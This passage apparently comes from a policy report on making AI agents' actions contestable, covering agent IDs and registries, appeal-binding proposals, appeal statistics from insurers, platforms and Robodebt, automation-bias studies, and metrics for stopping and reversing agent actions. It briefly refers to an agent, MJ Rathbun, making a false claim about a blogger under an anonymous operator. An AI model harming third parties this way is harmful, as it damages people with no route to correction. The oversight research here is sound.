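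### Agent identifiers and registration

A number plate lets a witness report a driver without knowing who the driver is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar tools for agents. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and memory. Identity binding, a separate process, would verify the identity of a person or company and link them to the agent or its actions.

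Existing identifiers do only part of this job. A login may lead only to a pseudonym, as it did with MJ Rathbun. An access token works only on the service that issued it, and several people can share an internet address. An ID that travelled with the agent could connect its activity on different platforms and subagents to the agent that created them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an earlier paper led by Chan, gives the example of a malfunctioning agent that spams discussion forums. One forum can block it, but it can then move to another. If it had to show the same ID everywhere, the next forum could recognise it.

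The blogger would also need a way to look up who is behind an ID. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for two levels of registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may access and its level of autonomy. To encourage deployers to register at this level, it would give them some legal protection. An outsider most needs to know the responsible deployer. Chan and colleagues leave open whether there should be a registry.

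*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin identity" for the link between an agent's action and a human principal. It describes establishing this link as a necessary first step whenever a human should be liable, and explains why this will be hard. In the paper's example, a household's agent makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, investigators ask who gained access to a defence contractor's network, and by then some of the agents no longer exist.

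Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity that identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate that people could trace to the owners. They do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and the matplotlib case supports that expectation. An operator who wants to stay anonymous has little reason to register unless the law or a platform such as GitHub requires it.

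The main objection is privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that thieves could steal identity records, and that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked activity logs to choose which agents to target. In his own case, Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not think a "witch hunt" would be productive.

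Chan and colleagues reply that linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only to authorised parties, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. Everyone else might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Chan and colleagues also accept that some uses of agents should not require identity binding.

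*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that splits the information needed to identify an agent's operator between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agent is theirs. The State Information Center can link the agent to a pseudonym but does not know the person's identity. Businesses dealing with the agent see neither half, and a legal authority has to compel both bodies to provide their information before it can identify the operator.

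He and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as strong as the legal process, because no technical barrier stops a state that can compel both bodies. Some of them work for organisations involved in the system. They report no results from its use because they wrote before its launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026.

These replies protect operators better than they help the blogger. He would first have to persuade a court or the police to act, which is a lot of effort over one false sentence in an email. But he may not need the operator's name. An intermediary could forward his complaint and send back the answer, and identify the operator only if he needed to sue.

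### Does the path reach the affected person?

Once the blogger knows who is responsible, he still has to find a forum and get the evidence. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agent systems, dividing the path of an action into seven stages, from permission to contestation. The last column of the table shows how many documents were clear about the closest feature coded in the audit.

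| Stage | Question about one action | Clear in |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised it, and within what limits? | 17 |
| Action | Which change mattered? | 40 |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect? | 37 |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | 6 |
| Validation | What independent evidence checked it? | 4 |
| Recovery | How can someone repair the effect? | 2 |
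| Contestation | How can an affected person obtain a review? | 1 |

The stages have to be linked for each action. The marketplace might have a complete log of its emails and a well-staffed complaints desk, but the desk may be unable to find the right log entry from the blogger's description. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend giving each action an identifier that outsiders can quote. The identifier would lead to a short record showing the action that affected them, the authority for it, the organisation responsible and how to seek a correction. Because the blogger would not need the full log, the customers' data would be protected. The organisation would also have to keep the record long enough for him to discover the harm.

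Developers often recognise that their agents affect outsiders. Of the 63 documents, 30 clearly discussed effects on third parties. Only one, the general design framework by Alfrink and colleagues, included a clear route for a challenge, and it does not describe a running agent.

For contestability, Shi and DiFranzo coded 28 of 63 documents as partial, 31 as unclear and only 3 as showing that a route was absent. These figures cannot show how many deployed agents lack an appeal route, because companies may not publish their complaints processes. Even if each document described one deployed system, which many do not, the share with some appeal route could be anywhere from 2 per cent (1 of 63) to 95 per cent (60 of 63). One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no independent check of it. They suggest interviewing affected people and auditing complaint systems to find out whether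 people can get a correction in practice.

### Settling the appeal route before the agent acts

Before its agent acts, a deployer could decide where and how people can object. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes a technical format for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is by one independent researcher and has not been adopted as a standard. It is dated 29 August 2026 and expires on 2 March 2027.

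In Pinto's example, which is much like the seller's, a platform authorises an agent to suspend Alice's account, and a signed record proves that the agent had permission. The record might not show where Alice can object, how long she has to do so, or whether the platform changed the appeal rules after suspending her.

Under the proposal, the platform puts the appeal terms in a separate file, including the forum, the procedure, the deadline, who may file and what happens when someone does. The platform calculates a digest of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and includes it in the signed permission. If the platform later cuts the deadline from 30 days to 3, the digest will no longer match. The forum can also sign to confirm that it has agreed to receive this kind of case.

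A dishonest platform could write the file after the suspension and backdate it. A claim that the terms came first therefore needs evidence of the order of events, such as the digest being included in the signed record of the system that carries out the suspension. This makes backdating harder but not impossible, since the platform may also control that system.

#### Notice and deadlines

If Alice can appeal only by logging in to her account, suspending the account also prevents her from appealing. If a deployment claims to give affected people access, Pinto therefore requires it to offer at least one route that does not depend solely on the disabled account. This could be a separately delivered code, another way to prove her identity or a public lookup page. A public page would suit the blogger, who never had an account, but a badly designed one could reveal to strangers that the marketplace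 suspects the seller of fraud.

Pinto also separates sending a notice from delivering it. A platform's signature proves only that it produced the notice. Delivery requires a verifiable receipt, and even a receipt doesn't prove that anyone read or understood the message. This matters for deadlines, because a filing period cannot start on a date that the platform merely asserts. Suppose Alice has 30 days to file and the notice reaches her 20 days after the suspension. She has 10 days left if the period began with the suspension, but all 30 if it began with delivery.

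#### What filing a challenge can do

The terms can give a filing one of three effects:

- no automatic effect;
- a hold, which stops an action that has not yet happened;
- a fence, which limits an action that has happened but is not yet final.

For example, the marketplace might announce the cancellations an hour in advance. If the seller files within that hour and the forum accepts her filing, a hold could stop the cancellations. If the marketplace permanently closes suspended accounts after 14 days, a fence could prevent the closure while leaving the suspension in place. Neither the hold nor the fence reverses anything or determines who is right. Pinto leaves the hearing and the remedy to other procedures.

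A platform can keep its promise of a hold or fence only if the system that controls the action has agreed beforehand to apply it. That system also needs a reliable way to order events, because a filing and a cancellation may arrive almost together and their timestamps may not show which came first. If filing is easy, any fraudster could file to delay a suspension. Pinto recommends using a fence or giving the filing no automatic effect where holds would create unacceptable risks.

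#### Why no forum gets the label "independent"

Software that checks the signatures can report whether the platform alone, several parties or a recognised outside body chose the forum. If the evidence is inadequate, it reports that the choice is indeterminate. It never reports that a forum is independent, because judging independence requires information such as ownership, funding and past decisions, which signatures do not reveal. For example, one company might control three keys and produce three valid signatures, and even a forum chosen by outsiders could favour the platform that sends it cases.

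Similarly, the format can prove what the appeal terms were, but not that they were fair. If the marketplace lets only account holders file appeals, the blogger can prove that this was the rule but still cannot file one.

Pinto specifies only one version in enough detail to run, and it is much narrower than the full proposal. Its deadline starts when the agent acts, filings have no automatic effect, and it does not check whether a notice arrived. The features that would help an outsider most, such as deadlines that start when a notice is delivered, have not been built. Programs in Python and Rust gave matching results in Pinto's tests, but Pinto controlled both the specification and the tests, and reports no use in a real deployment.

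The proposal also relies on deployers being willing to name a forum. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had little reason to do so. For someone in Shambaugh's position, the platform hosting the agent's account may be a more realistic forum, because it can act on the account without knowing who runs it.

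## How often does human review correct a wrong automated decision?

Few appeal statistics exist for AI agents, so the best evidence comes from older systems that handle large numbers of decisions. The table covers health insurers, social media platforms and YouTube's copyright software. Its figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF; the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026); Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026); and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which reports YouTube's own data.

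| Decisions | Period | Who decided first | Share contested | Share of contested decisions reversed | Who reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment denials, Medicare Advantage | 2024 | Insurers, using staff and software | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly | The same insurer |
| Treatment denials, traditional Medicare | 2022 | The public programme | 6.4% | 28.7% | The public programme |
| Platform moderation in the EU | Two years to February 2026 | Platforms, using staff and software | Not given | 30% | The same platform |
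| Disputes taken to Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | Platforms, using staff and software | Not given | 59% of those it could review | An outside body |
| YouTube Content ID copyright claims | 2025 | Almost always software | 0.51% | 67.4% | The rights holder who made the claim |

Wherever data show how many people contested a decision, only a small minority did. Those who did often won, but the reversal rates vary widely and do not all measure the same thing.

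### Health insurance denials

Medicare Advantage plans are privately run alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In 2024, the plans denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 appeals. Appeals reversed about 9 per cent of all denials, and some 3.6 million denials stood without review.

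Insurers use AI to process requests, but federal rules require a doctor or other health professional to review a denial made on medical grounds, so these decisions are not purely automated. The statistics do not separate denials that began with a software recommendation from other denials.

The chance of winning an appeal depended heavily on the insurer. Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of the denials that its members appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51.0 per cent. The share of denials that members appealed also varied, from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS.

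KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in 2025. This is not necessarily a fall from the earlier 80.7 per cent, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers. Insurers must publish this percentage on their websites but not the number of appeals, so a reader cannot tell whether a rate of zero means every appeal failed or nobody appealed.

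### Platform moderation

Under the Digital Services Act, users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed almost 50 million. The European Commission does not say how many decisions the platforms made in total, so these figures do not give a contest rate. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

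Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. It overturned 1,714 after looking at the content and upheld 1,193, which gives the 59 per cent overturn rate in the table. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. The overturn rate is 88 per cent if these defaults count as reversals, and 17 per cent if they count only towards the total number of decisions.

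Results were worst for account suspensions, the closest match to the marketplace seller's case. Users brought more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes, but the centre received the relevant content and reached a reasoned decision in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35 per cent of those. If a seller won by default, nobody would have examined whether she was a fraudster.

Even a reasoned decision may change nothing, because it does not bind the platform. Three civil society groups brought the centre disputes about hateful posts that platforms had left up. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 of these posts and overturned 68 per cent of the platforms' decisions, but knew of only a handful of cases in which the platform then complied. Its decisions took 65 days on average, in which time a suspended seller could lose most of her customers.

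The centre's caseload is growing. It received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and found breaches of platform rules in 86 per cent of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases*. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, by outside researchers, concluded in November 2026 that the system works but still has problems, including with the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions.

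### Copyright claims on YouTube

Content ID compares each uploaded video with reference files that rights holders provide. If it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks it or sends its advertising revenue to the rights holder. In 2025, it processed 2.5 billion claims, and uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them.

YouTube says it sends these disputes first to the rights holder who made the claim instead of judging them itself. If the rights holder does not reply within 30 days, the uploader wins. Many of the disputes that succeeded in the table may therefore have done so because the rights holder did not reply. In a small study of 29 disputed claims, cited in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), rights holders released 8 claims and let the other 21 expire.

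People also drop out at each stage. Uploaders lost 1.4 million disputes over claims that rights holders made in the second half of 2023. They appealed only 6 per cent of those losses, although 54 per cent of all appeals succeeded.

Content ID can make many errors in some kinds of case even though uploaders dispute few of its claims. Arnórsson and colleagues tested it by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. In their preliminary results, Content ID flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone, often because the rights information in its database was incomplete or unverified. They chose the test recordings themselves, so this error rate cannot be applied to all 2.5 billion claims. Rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90 per cent of claims, and an uploader who earns little from a video has little reason to object.

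In 2024, uploaders disputed manual Content ID claims about twice as often as automated ones (1.13 per cent against 0.54 per cent), according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. In 2025, they contested 9.9 per cent of removals requested through YouTube's public web form. These differences do not show that software decides better than people, because people probably make manual claims in harder cases and a removal takes the whole video down.

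### What a high overturn rate can mean

Suppose the marketplace's fraud agent suspends 1,000 sellers, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers reinstate 75. The overturn rate is 75 per cent, but at least three different situations could produce it:

| Explanation | Honest sellers suspended | Honest sellers who appeal | Fraudsters who appeal | Sellers reinstated | Honest sellers still suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
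| Bad first decisions | 750 | 75 | 25 | 75 honest | 675 |
| Selective appeals | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75 honest | 25 |
| Generous reviewers | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 honest, 65 fraudsters | 90 |

If the first decisions were bad, the marketplace should turn the agent off. If honest sellers are simply more likely to appeal, the agent is right 90 per cent of the time and the appeal system works well. If reviewers are generous, the marketplace lets 65 fraudsters back in and still misses most of the honest sellers.

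Real systems probably combine these explanations. Another, from KFF, is that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The denial could then have been reasonable given what the insurer knew. Similarly, the seller might win because she tells the reviewer about the blog post, which the agent had never seen.

Reviewers' incentives matter too. The outside bodies that hear disputes under the Digital Services Act currently charge users nothing, and the platform pays even if it wins. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so the bodies have a reason to attract as many users as possible. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They draw on their experience with a working group of platforms, which pay these fees. They call for a study of the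 problem but do not show that the bodies are lenient.

A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous, since the first decisions may be mostly right or reviewers may be deferring to them. To tell the explanations apart, evaluators have to check samples of both the reversals and the decisions that nobody contested. Without the second sample, they can't estimate what share of all wrongful actions is remedied.

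The low rate of contest is the pattern most likely to carry over to agents. The rate could be even lower for them, because a patient knows that her insurer has refused a treatment, while a customer whose order disappears may not know that anyone made a decision. The overturn rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on who appeals and who reviews, and they usually count one decision at a time. If a reviewer reinstates the seller but leaves her 40 orders cancelled, the marketplace could record a successful appeal even though most of the damage remains.

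### MiDAS and Robodebt

Two government systems show how errors can continue for years even when people have a formal right to appeal. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system that looked for benefit fraud. When records did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. Claimants who didn't answer could be found to have committed fraud and face a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. They had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

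The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its old cases. Robert Charette reported the results in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when people took part, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even so, people helped to produce roughly 10,000 false findings of fraud. The agency's review, which followed a federal lawsuit and growing public criticism, uncovered the scale of the problem after individual appeals had failed to do so. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

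Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual tax records. It often spread a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average her annual income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight. She would then appear to have hidden income while on benefits, and would receive a demand to repay money she did not owe.

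The government expanded the scheme nationally in 2016. Recipients could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in later cases. The government neither appealed his decisions nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn about them.

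In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, and it stopped relying on that method. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

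Carney's review was independent and legally correct, but it did not help other people with the same kind of debt because nothing forced the government to apply the ruling to them. The marketplace would repeat this failure if it reinstated the seller without reopening similar suspensions.

### Who contests AI, and how organisations resist

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examines 43 public disputes, most of which went beyond an ordinary appeal. Individuals usually acted after a direct and identifiable harm, such as a benefit cut. Public-interest groups took up harms spread across many people and brought related cases together. Unions, professional bodies and employees sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators also acted as challengers when they had little power over a company. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI has largely avoided paying fines in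 the EU by arguing that it is outside European jurisdiction.

The study identifies six ways in which organisations pushed back:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people whose home-care hours had risen, although nearly half of recipients had lost a substantial number |
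| Restrict who can challenge | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
| Defend the algorithm | Britain's prime minister called the algorithm that graded school-leavers in 2020 "robust" |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon continued a contested practice while it appealed against a fine |

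These tactics can add years to a dispute even when they fail. When Idaho refused to disclose its formula, the people affected argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017, they won a court order to replace the formula, but the state had still not fully implemented the replacement by 2026.

Four disputes ended within a year, including the one over British exam grades. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could see who was responsible, and the organisation had an easy alternative. Britain replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. The seller's case has some of these features, because the marketplace is clearly responsible and could have an employee check suspensions. But one small seller is unlikely to attract the publicity that helped to settle those disputes quickly.

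The 43 cases come from news reports, earlier research and an incident database, so they overrepresent prominent disputes. They show which tactics organisations use, but not how often. An organisation that quietly corrects its mistakes is unlikely to appear in the sample.

### Do reviewers judge independently?

An appeal to a person helps only if that person is willing and able to disagree with the automated decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies, found that most assumed, without evidence, that people would be. Some policies prohibited or restricted decisions made by software alone. Others let officials override the software or required their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that research gives little reason to expect people to perform these roles well, yet an agency can answer criticism of a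 flawed system by pointing to the human in charge.

Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show, preferably through experiments, that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that evidence. Doing this for every minor use of an agent would be slow and expensive, but a marketplace could run a similar test by giving its reviewers cases with known errors before it lets the agent suspend anyone.

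Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output, support part of Green's argument. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid. When the aid did not flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Both groups had the same gauges, but the students with the aid checked them less carefully.

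Professionals make similar mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms in a study published in 2023. An AI system suggested a rating for each, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
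| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. That group had only five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Other experiments found no such bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three studies from the Netherlands in 2023, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third study were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, though they may still have deferred too much to both. In the second study, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, but the third study did not reproduce this result.

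Real caseworkers can also catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had made some risk scores wrong. They found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them.

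In all these studies, people received a machine's advice before making their own decision. A reviewer on appeal instead sees a decision that the organisation has already acted on, along with an objection from the person affected. The objection might make the reviewer more alert, but reversing the decision means admitting that the organisation made a mistake. The experiments therefore cannot give an error rate for appeals.

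### What makes review better?

One approach is to make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that forced people to engage with the problem, for example by making them decide for themselves first. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less. Deployers that let reviewers choose the interface they like best may therefore get worse reviews.

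Reviewers also need evidence that they can check quickly. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in 2023 in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. A chart of the seller's hourly orders next to the time of the blog post would help her reviewer in this way, but a confident paragraph about "unusual order activity" would not.

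Outside review can improve the first decision as well as the appeal. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec simulated content moderation in a laboratory game. According to Sullivan and colleagues, adding an outside review body made the provider's own decisions more accurate. But the body's decisions in the experiment were binding, and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won. The current system under the Digital Services Act has neither feature in practice, so the result does not show that it improves moderation.

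US health insurance shows a similar pattern. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. In 2025, these insurers reversed 67 per cent of the denials that were appealed to them. The rate was lower in two kinds of insurance without this automatic step: 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers take the first appeal more seriously. The programmes also differ in their patients and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

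### Do appeals make decisions seem fairer?

People value a fair hearing for its own sake, so an appeal could matter even when the decision stands. Experimental results are mixed on whether it does. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios published a large online experiment in which participants contested a social media moderation decision. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs they tested made the decision seem fairer or improved participants' trust or sense of control. Many participants used their appeals to object to the moderation system as a whole, which a review of one decision could not address.

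In a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people judged different procedures for deciding on a loan. The option to contest the decision made a procedure seem fairer, but human oversight of the algorithm had no detectable effect on perceived fairness. Participants may have cared more about being able to respond than about having a human involved, though the study covered only one imagined scenario.

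In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They preferred a human reviewer, a quick result and a chance to take part, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Some of their reasons were practical, since they expected the reviewer in such a review to understand their situation better and to be more likely to decide in their favour.

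These studies measured people's impressions of mostly hypothetical decisions, so a pleasant appeal process could score well while correcting few errors. A deployer that surveys sellers about fairness also needs to check how many honest sellers got their accounts back.

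## How can contestability and override capacity be measured?

To find out what share of honest sellers got their accounts back, the marketplace has to know how many its agent wrongly suspended, including those who never appealed. A log of stop orders has the same problem because it leaves out harmful actions that nobody tried to stop. Measurement therefore has to start from everything the agent did and follow each action through every stage at which someone could block, reverse or correct it.

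Most of an agent's steps only involve reading or drafting, so it is more useful to count consequential actions, which change someone's situation outside the agent. The fraud agent took 81 such actions in the seller's case: one suspension, 40 cancellations and 40 emails.

### Measuring stops

Five measures cover most of what a stop has to do:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Blockable share | Consequential actions that an authorised person could have blocked before they took effect, divided by all consequential actions |
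| Stop success rate | Stop orders after which the agent caused no further effects beyond a set time limit, divided by all stop orders |
| Stop latency | Time from the order until the agent causes no further effects |
| Effects after the halt | Number and reversibility class of the effects that follow the order |
| False stop rate | Legitimate tasks that a stop interrupted, divided by all legitimate tasks |

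If an employee has to approve only suspensions, the blockable share in the seller's case is 1 in 81, or about 1 per cent. Holding the emails for an hour so that an employee can cancel them raises the share to 41 in 81, or 51 per cent. An action should count as blockable only if the employee sees enough to judge it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one tool call.

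The slowest cases matter most when measuring stop latency. Suppose that in 100 test stops, 90 take 2 seconds, 8 take 30 seconds, and 2 take 20 minutes because a queue of emails keeps running. The median is 2 seconds and the mean is 28 seconds. But if the queue sends an email every 3 seconds, 400 emails go out during each of the two slowest stops. Testers have to report stops that never work separately, because those stops have no latency to average, and leaving them out could make the average improve as more stops fail.

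Latency is measured from the stop order, but the harm may have started much earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors arise and spread in long agent tasks, lists detection delay as a separate measure. If the employee takes 15 minutes to notice a wrongful suspension, shortening the stop from 2 seconds to 1 barely helps. If the button works 95 per cent of the time but employees notice only 40 per cent of harmful runs in time to press it, they will stop 38 per cent of those runs.

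The false stop rate is necessary because stopping can also do harm. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. For AI agents, *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) pairs its measure of successful stops with a set of harmless tasks, since a mechanism that halted every agent would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Measuring reversal

Testers can measure reversal by counting how many effects were restored exactly, how many were compensated for and how many remain. Suppose the marketplace reactivates the seller's account, recreates 24 of the 40 orders and gets 30 of the 40 customers to read a correction. It has restored 1 of the 81 effects and compensated for 54, which leaves 26. Reporting each type of action separately is better than giving a combined figure of 68 per cent, which would give a single email the same weight as the seller's account.

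Testers also need to measure how long each reversal took and what damage it did to others, such as how many legitimate later changes it overwrote. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording unrecovered effects and their cost, because consequences outside a system can remain after the system is restored. Technical recovery tests such as UndoBench do not cover these consequences.

### Correction yield

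Correction yield is the share of all wrongful actions that end in an effective remedy. When every correction depends on a challenge, it is the product of four rates, each calculated only among wrongful actions:

correction yield = P(notice reached) × P(contest | notice) × P(upheld | valid contest) × P(effective remedy | upheld)

The vertical bar means "given". Here is an example with invented numbers:

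| Stage | Rate | Sellers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly suspends sellers | – | 300 |
| Notice reaches the seller | 80% | 240 |
| The seller files a challenge | 15% | 36 |
| The reviewer upholds it | 70% | about 25 |
| The seller gets an effective remedy | 80% | about 20 |

The marketplace corrects about 20 of the 300 wrongful suspensions, a yield of 6.7 per cent. Yet it could truthfully report that its reviewers uphold 70 per cent of valid challenges.

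The formula also shows where an improvement would help most:

| Change | Sellers corrected | Correction yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6.7% |
| Notice reaches everyone | 25 | 8.4% |
| Reviewers uphold every valid challenge | 29 | 9.6% |
| Every upheld challenge brings an effective remedy | 25 | 8.4% |
| The filing rate doubles to 30% | 40 | 13.4% |

Even if the other three stages worked perfectly, the yield could not exceed the filing rate of 15 per cent. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025) suggests ways to raise that rate. People subject to algorithmic decisions asked for cooperation in making sense of the decision, support in contesting it and a proper account of who was responsible. The marketplace could offer this help to a random half of suspended sellers and compare the filing rates of the two groups.

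A marketplace can also correct decisions that nobody has challenged. If it reopened similar cases after the first successful appeals and restored another 100 honest sellers, it would have corrected 120 of the 300, or 40 per cent. It should report those 100 separately, because it corrected them on its own initiative.

The marketplace also has to define "effective remedy" in advance. A reasonable definition might require an active account, an offer to recreate each order and a correction sent to every customer, all within three days. Without a deadline, reinstating a seller after she has closed her business would count as a success. The marketplace should also measure time to decision separately, again showing the slowest cases.

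Reviewers can also reverse correct actions. Suppose the agent suspended 2,700 real fraudsters as well, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers reinstate 10. The wrongful reversal rate, which is the share of contested correct actions that reviewers reverse, is 10 per cent. The overall overturn rate is 35 out of 136, or 26 per cent, but it combines 25 correct reversals with 10 wrongful ones. If reviewers accepted every appeal, the correction yield would rise to 9.6 per cent, but all 100 fraudsters who appealed would return to the site. Anyone who publishes a correction yield should therefore publish the wrongful reversal rate beside it.

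### Deciding which actions were wrongful

These rates can be interpreted only once someone has decided which suspensions were wrongful. The number of wrongful suspensions depends on which of the two standards from Freiesleben and colleagues the tester applies. Suspending an honest seller is always a normative error, but it is not an epistemic error if the true probability of fraud for sellers like her exceeds the marketplace's threshold.

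Freiesleben and colleagues also define a weaker category, "somewhere contestable", for decisions where the system makes an epistemic error about some close case, though not necessarily about this one. They prove that three common kinds of explanation can establish only this or something weaker, even when people's intuitions about the case are right. In one of their examples, built on German credit data, a model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. It makes little sense that asking for more should help, but the model's mistake could be accepting the larger loan, in which case the rejection was correct. A tester therefore should not count a strange explanation as proof that a decision was wrong.

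Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal, and a tester can turn each into a test. One is disagreement between models that are equally well supported. Let *q* be the share of such models that would suspend the seller. If the marketplace picked one of them at random, the probability of an epistemic error would be at least:

min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

Suppose 70 out of 100 models would suspend her. If suspension is correct, 30 models are wrong, and otherwise 70 are, so the chance of an error is at least 30 per cent. This assumes that the data about her are accurate and that the marketplace has no good reason to prefer its own model. A result of zero does not show that the decision is correct, because all the models could share a mistake.

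Small samples understate the disagreement. If the full set of models is evenly split, the true bound is 50 per cent. A tester who draws only two models has an even chance of recording zero disagreement or 50 per cent, so the estimate averages 25 per cent.

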